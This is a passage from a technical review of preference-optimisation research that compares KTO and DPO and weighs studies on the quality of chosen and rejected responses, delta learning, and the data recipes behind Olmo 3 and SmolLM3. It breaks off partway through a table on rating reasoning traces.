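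The formula can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn from. If the model strongly disfavours a correct solution because it uses an unfamiliar method, KTO gives that solution little weight too. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. If a response's log-probability has moved 40 below the reference point, its distance is −4 at β = 0.1 but only −0.4 at β = 0.01, where its weight is 0.24. These changes would also restore the influence of mislabelled responses.

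KTO has no protection against wrong labels at the start of training, when every response has a distance of zero. The protection develops only as the model learns from other examples.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the shape of the weight by changing the value function. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with labels from a judge model. Standard KTO scored 53.5 on GSM8K and 52.6 on BBH. With a value function that gives each response a DPO-shaped weight, σ(−d), the scores were 42.5 and 43.2. With a constant weight, they were 42.0 and 6.1. These results are evidence for KTO's shape, but the DPO-shaped weight also starts out twice as large as KTO's, so larger updates may explain part of the difference.

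### What pairs hold fixed

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty can't explain why one was chosen. Difficulty can affect unpaired labels, though, because users may give a thumbs-up to most answers to easy questions and a thumbs-down to most answers to hard ones.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100 answers to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones. Users label 90 of the easy answers and 20 of the hard ones desirable. Short answers make up 80% of the easy group and 20% of the hard group, and within each group length is unrelated to the label. Across the whole dataset, 69% of desirable answers are short, but only 27% of undesirable ones are. Length therefore looks like a strong clue to quality, even though it makes no difference within either group.

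A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so raising the probability of many short answers and lowering the probability of many long ones can teach it to be brief on every prompt. A model that treated each prompt separately wouldn't have this problem. KTO's reference point doesn't correct for the difference between prompts, because all the examples in a batch share one estimate.

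*PIPA* (2025) shows that DPO is equivalent to a method that assumes good and bad responses are equally likely for every prompt. Paired data satisfies this assumption because each pair contains one good response and one bad one.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, also separate what DPO learns from the format of its data. They rewrite its average loss as a score for each response plus a term that doesn't depend on the labels. The score is the response's chance of beating another response to the same prompt, minus one half. By this account, a method could in principle learn the same thing from single responses if each were scored relative to the other possible responses to its prompt, but a thumbs-up doesn't provide that comparison.

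When two responses share an opening, DPO's updates to that opening cancel exactly, but KTO's cancel only if the responses have equal weights and appear in the same batch. For example, if the desirable response has a distance of 1 and the undesirable one a distance of 3, their weights are 0.20 and 0.05, so the net update makes the shared opening more likely.

Cancellation concentrates DPO's update on the difference between two responses, but it can cause problems when they are almost identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) reports that DPO failed on a dataset of tool calls and attributes the failure to the similarity of the good and bad responses, which often differed only in the value of one parameter.

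### Splitting a pair into two labels

Splitting a preference pair for KTO loses the information that the label was a comparison. Suppose a judge scores the responses in one pair 9 and 8 out of 10 and those in another pair 3 and 2. After splitting, the response that scored 8 is labelled undesirable and the one that scored 3 is labelled desirable. DPO never compares these two responses, because they belong to different pairs.

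Splitting comparisons into single labels sometimes loses little information. If A beats B and B beats C on the same prompt, B gets one desirable and one undesirable label. KTO's weight is the same at d and −d, so B's two updates cancel if the λs are equal and both labels are in the same batch. The remaining updates raise A's probability and lower C's, as the comparisons imply.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried keeping only one response per prompt, so that no two responses in the training data formed a pair. On UltraFeedback, this version of KTO scored 50.0 on GSM8K, compared with 53.5 for KTO on all the responses and 40.0 for DPO. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, keeping one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%. A Mistral-7B model trained with KTO on the remaining data still had a win rate of 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the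 margin of error.

The KTO paper treats the OpenAssistant test as representative of naturally unpaired feedback, but the test is easier in one important way. Its labels still came from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so if chance decides which response to keep, hard prompts are as likely as easy ones to supply a desirable example. The test shows that KTO can work without both halves of a pair, but not that it works when users like most answers to easy questions and few answers to hard ones.

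### Unequal numbers of good and bad responses

Unpaired datasets often have far more labels of one kind than the other. KTO can compensate through the weights λ_D and λ_U. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D n_D to λ_U n_U between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable responses. If there are ten undesirable responses for every desirable one and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

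"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on imbalanced data by discarding 90% of the desirable responses and setting λ_D, the weight on desirable responses, to 13.33. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO on the remaining data still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. The weights can balance the total influence of desirable and undesirable responses, but they can't replace the variety of the missing examples.

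A more extreme test by Guo and colleagues exposed this limit. They trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, after removing 99% of either the desirable or the undesirable responses. A judge model compared the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. KTO's win rate was 48.3% with 1% of the undesirable responses left, but only 22.6% with 1% of the desirable ones left. In the second case, the model often produced repetitive, meaningless text, and raising β by a factor of ten or a hundred didn't solve the problem.

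The data still contained enough information for a different method to succeed. Guo and colleagues' own loss has a separate setting for how strongly to keep the model near the reference model. At the original setting, it did even worse than KTO, but after they tuned that setting, it reached 57.2% with the same 1% of desirable responses.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* found the same asymmetry. Removing desirable responses did much more damage than removing undesirable ones, even with λ_D and λ_U set to balance the two groups. A likely reason is that a desirable response gives the model an example to follow, while making an undesirable response less likely doesn't determine what should replace it.

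*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for imbalanced data, such as 90% good responses and 10% bad ones. The evidence for using KTO is stronger in this case than when good responses are scarce.

### DPO and KTO on the same data

Early results strongly favoured KTO. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues, replacing DPO with KTO raised GSM8K accuracy by 13.5 points. People preferred Mistral-7B's answers to reference answers from OpenAssistant 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% after DPO, with 214 comparisons for each.

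Such comparisons are hard to make fair because the two methods need different settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with a learning rate (the size of each training step) 2 to 10 times that of DPO. When each preference pair is split into two examples, KTO also takes twice as many steps as DPO at the same batch size. *Humanline* (2025) avoids the extra steps by doubling KTO's batch size.

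Guo and colleagues tried each method at a range of β values. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results:

| Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, ordinary win rate (%) | 19.8 | 14.6 |
| MT-Bench, conversation quality out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| ARC, school science questions | 61.8 | 55.4 |
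| IFEval | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Neither method is better overall. Much of DPO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 disappears with length control, so its answers probably won partly by being longer. KTO can lengthen answers too. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β at 0.1, the average length under KTO rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate fell. Ethayarajh and colleagues, however, had earlier found that KTO kept the average length roughly constant, even without SFT first.

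*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which is mainly about a DPO loss that corrects wrong labels, includes a larger comparison of KTO and DPO. It trained three models for one pass through UltraFeedback and measured the win rate of a paired version of KTO against DPO on seven sets of prompts. KTO's average win rate was 49.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 56.7% for Phi-2 and 50.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, and it beat DPO in 11 of the 21 comparisons. The choice of model thus mattered more than any general advantage of KTO, so a result from one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

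### Is KTO more robust to noise?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also repeats the common claim that KTO is more robust to noisy labels than DPO. There is good reason to expect this for random errors, because KTO's gradient reduces the influence of labels that contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. The comparisons above can't confirm it, because they used ordinary labels with an unknown error rate, and a win for KTO could have other causes, such as better settings.

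A test by Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SeaPO*, comes closer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, where each prompt has one chosen response and three others. In one version of the data, they picked the rejected response at random from those three, so it was sometimes about as good as the chosen one. In another, they had the model rewrite good answers to include errors of fact, errors of logic or invented information. They then averaged seven scores for mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness:

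| Rejected responses | DPO | KTO | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen | 64.8 | 65.7 | 0.9 |
| With added errors | 69.4 | 70.2 | 0.8 |

The model had scored 64.3 before training. Rao and colleagues conclude that DPO is more susceptible to noise, but KTO's lead hardly changed when the rejected responses became clearly worse. It should have shrunk if resistance to noise explained it. Using clearly worse rejected responses added about 4.5 points under either method, five times as much as switching from DPO to KTO. The average also hides large changes on individual benchmarks. With randomly chosen rejected responses, KTO raised one TruthfulQA score by 8.6 points and lowered BBH by 8.1.

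KTO's weighting helps less with systematic errors. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the model can learn that preference, and the mistaken labels will then match what it has learned. Correct labels that favour short answers will contradict it, so KTO will give them less weight.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to B, but the reference model produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. At β = 1, the ideal DPO model produces A 27% of the time, so the minority's choice remains more likely. With equal λs, KTO keeps raising the probability of A relative to B.

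This worst case is unlikely at the usual settings. At β = 0.1, the ideal DPO model in the same example produces A about 94% of the time. B, the minority's choice, remains more likely than A only if the reference model favours B by more than 58 to 1.

KTO's response to contradictory labels also has a drawback when people genuinely disagree. DPO's ideal margin is 0.4 for a 60–40 split and 2.2 for a 90–10 split. KTO pushes towards the majority's choice in both cases, though less strongly for the 60–40 split, and does not stop at any finite margin. This is useful if the other 40% of labels are mistakes. If they come from people who want something different, KTO trains the model to disregard them, which Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise as a fairness problem.

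## Must the chosen response be good, or only better than the rejected one?

In 2025, Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most, while Geng and colleagues concluded that a weak response can serve as the chosen one if the rejected one is weaker still. Both teams started their main experiments from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 with imitation training but no preference training. The starting model therefore can't explain why their conclusions differ, but the teams also used different responses, tests, training settings and measures of quality.

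### Evidence that the chosen response matters most

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers. The average scores, from the best tier to the worst, were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. The researchers then trained a model on several combinations of tiers, running each combination three times with different random seeds and averaging the results. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 with length control.

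| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Average gap in score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 |

When the worst response was always rejected, raising the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points. When the best response was always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected. But the first comparison also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A fairer comparison is between pairs that choose the best response over a low one and pairs that choose a low response over the worst, since their gaps are similar. The pairs with the better chosen response still score 8.7 points higher.

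Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the effect of better chosen responses from that of a wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. In two comparisons with nearly equal gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. In two others, the chosen responses were identical, and widening the gap with worse rejected responses added 1.4 and 0.8 points.

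These changes in quality and gap were similar in size. The chosen responses' average scores differed by 2.2 and 3.0 units, and the gaps by 1.6 and 3.2. Each unit of chosen quality therefore raised the test score by 2.3 to 4.0 points, and each unit of gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9. The pattern was similar on the other tests. At equal gaps, better chosen responses raised MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K scores by 0.7 to 3.1 points. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap changed these scores by less than a point and slightly lowered GSM8K.

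Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points with chosen quality "held constant". But in those comparisons, the dataset with the wider gap also had better chosen responses, by 0.6 units in one case and 1.4 in the other, so the runs with identical chosen responses are better evidence.

The comparison with SFT is the strongest support for their view. SFT on the best responses alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8. DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst ones as rejected reached 36.5, so imitation could account for nearly all the gain on this test. When the model generated the rejected responses during training, DPO scored 37.6. On the smaller OpenAssistant 2 dataset, SFT scored 18.7 and this form of DPO scored 19.0. Their approximation predicts this similarity when β is small.

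All of this relies on a reward model's scores to measure quality. Pan and colleagues defend this choice with a test on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a judge model ranked the responses differently. Training on the reward model's selections gave better results. Still, the average score doesn't capture every difference that affects training. Two of their datasets shared the same rejected responses, and the average scores of their chosen responses differed by only 0.58 units, but the trained models differed by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, more than the other comparisons would lead us to expect.

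### What the rejected response contributes

Pan and colleagues say that results show no consistent trend as the rejected response gets better or worse. But on UltraFeedback, scores on three of the five tests (AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval) rise at every step as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens from 2.29 to 7.61. The AlpacaEval 2 score, for example, goes from 33.6 to 34.2, 34.5 and 36.5. Four unrelated results would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so a single series is only suggestive. On OpenAssistant 2, the AlpacaEval 2 scores don't follow the same order.

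The size of the chosen response's advantage also depends on the test. The next table shows the changes on UltraFeedback from one end of each series to the other.

| Test | Chosen response improves from low to best | Rejected response worsens from high to worst |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +3.5 |
| MMLU | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| GSM8K | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| IFEval | +0.9 | +1.4 |

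The chosen response has a large advantage on AlpacaEval 2 but none on GSM8K or IFEval, even though the middle column includes the effect of a wider gap. The claim that the chosen response's quality "dominates" is therefore best supported for open-ended answers scored by a judge model.

SFT also did worse than DPO outside AlpacaEval 2. DPO trained with the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected scored 64.8 on MMLU, 77.4 on IFEval and 62.2 on TruthfulQA. SFT on the same chosen responses scored 61.6, 74.1 and 57.1, and its MMLU and IFEval scores were slightly lower than the model's scores before training. The two methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference. But if the model learned only from the chosen responses, we wouldn't expect the rejected ones to help this much.

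Training on the poorest pairs, with low-tier responses chosen over the worst ones, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 13.1 points. Replacing the low-tier responses with the best ones added less than that. If the low-tier responses were worse than the model's own, this would be strong evidence that a gap between weak responses can be enough to improve a model. We can't tell whether they were, because Pan and colleagues give no reward-model score for the model's own answers.

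### On-policy and off-policy responses

All the responses in these tiers are off-policy, meaning they came from other models or from people. Developers often add on-policy responses because these contain the trained model's own mistakes, which are more useful to correct than mistakes it would almost never make.

Before training, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT for each of 10% or 20% of the prompts and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. They dropped the existing rejected response and paired the new response with the existing chosen one. The higher-scoring response in this pair became the chosen response, and the other became the rejected response.

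| Chosen responses in the original data | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

The paper concludes that on-policy responses amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. The larger gain with high-quality data supports this. The gain with low-quality data may be overstated, because its baseline is inconsistent. The baseline score of 25.8 matches the run with low-tier chosen responses, but the listed average quality, −4.18, belongs to the medium tier, which scored 26.7. Measured from 26.7, the gain is 1.0 point instead of 1.9.

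The result for high-quality data is harder to reconcile with the view that rejected responses matter little. Changing a tenth of the pairs added 4.9 points, while varying the rejected response in every pair had moved the score by only 2.9. If most of the new samples became rejected responses, the source of a rejected response may matter more than its score. If many became chosen responses, the gain could come from better chosen responses. Pan and colleagues don't say how often each happened. They describe the mixed datasets as sharing the same chosen responses, but the replacement procedure doesn't guarantee that.

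Increasing the share of on-policy data from 10% to 20% brought no improvement. Pan and colleagues avoided higher shares because earlier researchers had found that relying heavily on on-policy data could make training unstable.

### Going beyond the chosen response

Geng and colleagues' "delta learning hypothesis" is that a model can improve by training on pairs whose chosen response is no better than the model's own output, as long as it is better than the rejected response in some useful respect.

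They first tested this with a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, to write responses with an exact number of headings, checked the number automatically, and collected 16,384 training examples. They then trained the same model on pairs of these responses and counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

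| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 (reversed-pair control) | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 (zero-gap control) | 6.1 |

A calculation explains the direction of these changes. Suppose that a single parameter, θ, controls the number of headings, and that a response with n headings has a probability proportional to exp(θn). The gradient of its log-probability with respect to θ is n minus the model's current average. For SFT on a response with three headings, this is 3 − 5.9 = −2.9, so SFT reduces the number of headings. DPO subtracts the gradient of the rejected response, which has two headings, from that of the chosen one, giving (3 − 5.9) − (2 − 5.9) = 1. The model's average cancels, so DPO adds headings whenever the chosen response has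 more than the rejected one, even if both have fewer than the average. The reversed pair gives −1 and the zero-gap pair gives 0.

This gradient does not set three headings as a target. After training, the model made almost every word a new heading. The experiment shows that a model can go far beyond its chosen responses, but here the result was plainly worse for a reader.

When responses share parameters, training can change the probability of responses absent from the data, so Pan and colleagues' theorem that such responses get no update doesn't hold. In the same calculation, raising θ by 0.1 makes a response with ten headings about twice as likely relative to one with three, even if no training response has ten.

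The theorem can't establish that the chosen responses set a ceiling on what a real language model can learn. If it applied to real models, DPO couldn't change their answers to any prompt outside the training data, and Pan and colleagues' own gains on benchmarks would be impossible. Their advice to include excellent responses in the data may still be sound, since a model is unlikely to learn an unfamiliar fact from the difference between two responses that both lack it.

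### From headings to general ability

The number of headings is a poor measure of quality, so Geng and colleagues also tested responses that differed more broadly. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answer 50,000 prompts, always using the most likely next token. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own responses to the smaller model's. No chosen response could be better than what the model already produced for that prompt.

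| Training | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the model's own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, own responses preferred | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's responses preferred | 63.2 |

The 0.4-point gain is too small to be strong evidence on its own, and one of the eight scores, on the reasoning test BBH, fell by 1.3 points. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs is more convincing, because both used the same responses and differed only in which ones were labelled chosen. The result also fits Won and colleagues' theoretical finding that a model can learn when its own responses are the chosen ones.

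SFT and DPO differed much more in a pilot experiment. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. SFT on the remaining chosen responses cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The chosen responses were weak on average, but GPT-4's scores had determined which response was chosen for each prompt, so some may have been better than anything the trained model would have written.

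### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and applied the size rule to the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the computation needed for the original dataset, but the trained model matched the one trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs.

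| Test | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen 2.5 3B | After DPO on 3B over 1.5B | After DPO on Tülu 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| PopQA, questions about facts | 29.6 | 15.7 | 31.7 | 30.3 |

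The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 pairs isn't meaningful, since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, following the practice of Tülu 3's developers. The two datasets performed about equally well even though GPT-4o rated the Tülu 3 chosen responses higher, at 4.44 out of 5 against 3.98.

The chosen responses were weak on some tasks but not on others. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote them, was no better than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but it was stronger on seven of the 11 tests and twice as accurate on MATH. Those seven tests accounted for about 85% of the total gain, so much of the improvement could have come from imitating a model that was better at those tasks.

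That can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model scored twice as high as Qwen 2.5 3B on AlpacaEval 2 and beat it by 5.7 points on GSM8K. It also gained 7.3 points on IFEval, where Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than the starting model. A run with even smaller models gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 45.8, wrote the chosen responses, and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones. Training raised the model's average from 57.2 to 59.3 and its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores only 66.2 on GSM8K.

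Other checks suggest the recipe doesn't depend on one way of labelling or one starting model. When GPT-4o relabelled the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. The same recipe raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another openly documented model, from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's original preference data gave 54.8.

The model that writes the chosen responses can also be the worse one in some respect. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, is easier than Qwen 2.5 1.5B to manipulate with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After DPO on pairs that favored the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's, Tülu's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu learned this weakness from the difference between the two Qwen models. But resistance also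 fell, to 82.0, after training on pairs from two Llama models, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1 after training on the Tülu 3 pairs. The prompts that all three datasets shared may be part of the cause.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple way of sorting points into two classes. Each point is a list of d random numbers, and its correct class depends on which side of a boundary it falls on. We can represent each model as an arrow at right angles to its boundary, with θ* as the arrow for the correct boundary. A model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and θ*, divided by 180°. A student that is right 80% of the time is therefore 36° from θ*, and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° from it.

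For each point, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's. If the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Averaged over all points, the student's arrow moves in the direction

θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c is the better teacher's arrow and θ_r the worse teacher's, both scaled to length 1. The part of this difference that points along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if the student is better than both.

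The rest of the difference points sideways and comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm when it reinforces the student's own error. Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosines of the angles between θ* and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The student improves at first if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap,

where the overlap is the dot product of the sideways parts of the student's arrow and of the teachers' difference. In the example, the left side is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right side is typically about 0.2 in size with ten dimensions, which is enough to swamp the signal. With 2,000 dimensions it is typically only about 0.013, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve this student when there are more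 than 2,000 dimensions.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not necessarily a large one. If the errors of the student and both teachers are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2% accuracy in this example. If training continues too long, the student ends up following only the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, lower than either teacher's.

The student does much better in this example if the teachers make similar mistakes, because shared errors cancel when one arrow is subtracted from the other. If the teachers' errors point in exactly the same direction, and the student's error is still unrelated to them, the student can reach about 87%. This is a possible reason to use two models from the same family, though language models are far more complicated than this example. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model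 and no weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

### How weak can the chosen response be?

The condition in the proof depends on the gap between the teachers and sets no minimum quality for the better one. But Geng and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest there is a minimum. They made 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination, always choosing the larger model's response. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, and they measured the gap as the difference between two models' average ratings.

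Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 and then levelled off. To study chosen quality, Geng and colleagues took the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced a smaller gain than those from the larger models, but models stronger than about the level of Tülu-3-8B-SFT added little further gain. Taking the best result favours larger models, because the 72-billion-parameter model had six possible partners and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had only one. The finding that stronger models added little is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

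However, the position of the threshold is uncertain, because the Qwen 2.5 family has no model between the 1.5B, which averages 45.8, and the 3B, which averages 57.5. Chosen responses might need to be almost as good as the starting model's own, or they might work nearly as well when they are several points worse.

Good responses weren't always enough either. Tülu got worse when it was trained on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then pushes the model away from good behaviour. Mislabelled pairs may be a simpler part of the explanation, since the size rule will often label the worse response as chosen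 when two models are close in ability.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a stricter standard. Filtered DPO uses a reward model to compare each chosen response with one the model in training generates for the same prompt, and discards the pair if the chosen response scores lower. This keeps the model from learning to imitate responses worse than its own. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that such a filter can also discard useful pairs, since models improved when many chosen responses were no better than the models' own.

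### How far the two sets of results can be reconciled

The threshold could explain much of the disagreement. If the responses in Pan and colleagues' low and medium tiers are well below the level of Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own answers, replacing them with better ones should help a great deal, as it did. If they are already above that level, the results contradict Geng and colleagues' finding that further improvements in chosen quality add little. Scoring Tülu-3-8B-SFT's answers with the same reward model would show which is the case.

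A similar explanation may apply to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that widening it stopped helping beyond a certain point. If Pan and colleagues' pairs were all beyond that point, changing the rejected response would make little difference. But one team measured the gap in reward-model scores and the other in GPT-4o ratings, and no conversion exists between them.

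The choice of tests also matters. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues base their conclusions on an average of 11 tests that includes AlpacaEval 2, so a benefit specific to that test would be much less visible in their average. The choice of tests can't fully explain the different findings, though, because the 3B-over-1.5B pairs did better than the Tülu 3 pairs on AlpacaEval 2 itself, even though their chosen responses were rated lower.

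The two teams also got their responses from different sources. Pan and colleagues picked the best of five responses to each prompt, drawn from a mixture of models. Geng and colleagues used one model for all the chosen responses and another for all the rejected ones, so the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones in the same ways across the whole dataset. A model may learn a consistent difference more easily than one that changes from prompt to prompt, but neither team tested this.

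Finally, the training settings differed. Pan and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, with β at 0.1 and two passes through the data. Geng and colleagues made one pass and tuned the learning rate and β separately for each dataset. This tuning can make datasets look more alike, because each is trained with the settings that suit it best. Geng and colleagues' version of DPO also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so their β values of 5 and 10 aren't comparable with 0.1. For a response of 300 tokens, a β of 5 is equivalent to about 0.017 in the standard loss.

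Both sets of results show that training improves the model less when the chosen responses are much worse than what it already writes, and that the model learns little from pairs with no real difference in quality. They conflict on how much the model gains from chosen responses that are much better than its own.

### Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

*Olmo 3* adopted Geng and colleagues' size rule after the usual way of improving preference data failed. Updating the models that wrote the responses for a judge to compare made the trained model worse than one trained on the older OLMo 2 preference data. According to RLHF Book's slides, *from research to practice*, the developers fixed the problem by forcing weak models into the pool of models, using the worst response as the rejected one, and adding pairs made with the size rule.

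The preference data for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 therefore contains several kinds of pairs. Some are size-rule pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, as in the reasoning version, but with reasoning mode switched off in both models. For others, a GPT model judged responses from the revised pool. The developers also extended some Tülu 3 prompts into longer conversations. They paired responses for the final turn either from the same two Qwen3 models or from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

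This experience supports Geng and colleagues' view that the gap matters, since a newer pool of models didn't help until the developers made sure it also produced weak responses. It doesn't show that weak chosen responses are enough, because pairing a strong 32-billion-parameter model with a very weak one provides both a good chosen response and a large gap.

*SmolLM3*, Hugging Face's account of building a 3-billion-parameter model, describes a similar choice. For the model's reasoning mode, the developers paired chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. They trained on these pairs with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO that D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). APO has one version for chosen responses that are better than the model's own and another for chosen responses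 that are worse. The first aims to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The second makes both less likely, but reduces the rejected one's probability more. Developers using APO must therefore decide how the chosen responses compare with the model's own, whereas standard DPO uses the same loss in either case.

Pairs of this kind don't reliably produce gains as large as Geng and colleagues reported. Curci and colleagues used Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected responses and either Qwen3 4B or Qwen3 32B for the chosen ones. Across eight runs, the average change in benchmark scores ranged from −1.0 to +1.6 points, and the average fell in three of them. To check whether a mismatch between model and prompts explained these results, they also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the prompts designed for it, and the average changes were still smaller than one point. In the eight runs,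 results varied less with the wider pairing. The average changes stayed between −0.1 and +0.3 when the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, but ranged from −1.0 to +1.6 when they came from Qwen3 4B.

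## In reasoning tasks, what part of the quality gap does the model learn from?

A program can check the final answer to a math problem, so researchers can vary whether the answer is correct separately from how good the reasoning is. Lee and colleagues at Capital One did this with reasoning models, which write a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. They concluded that only a little of the signal comes from the answer's correctness and most comes from the reasoning. Their experiments support the claim about correctness better than the claim about reasoning.

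### Five ratings for each trace

Lee and colleagues controlled the generator-level gap by deciding which models wrote the chosen and rejected traces. To measure the sample-level gap, they had a judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each trace from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a high rating | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
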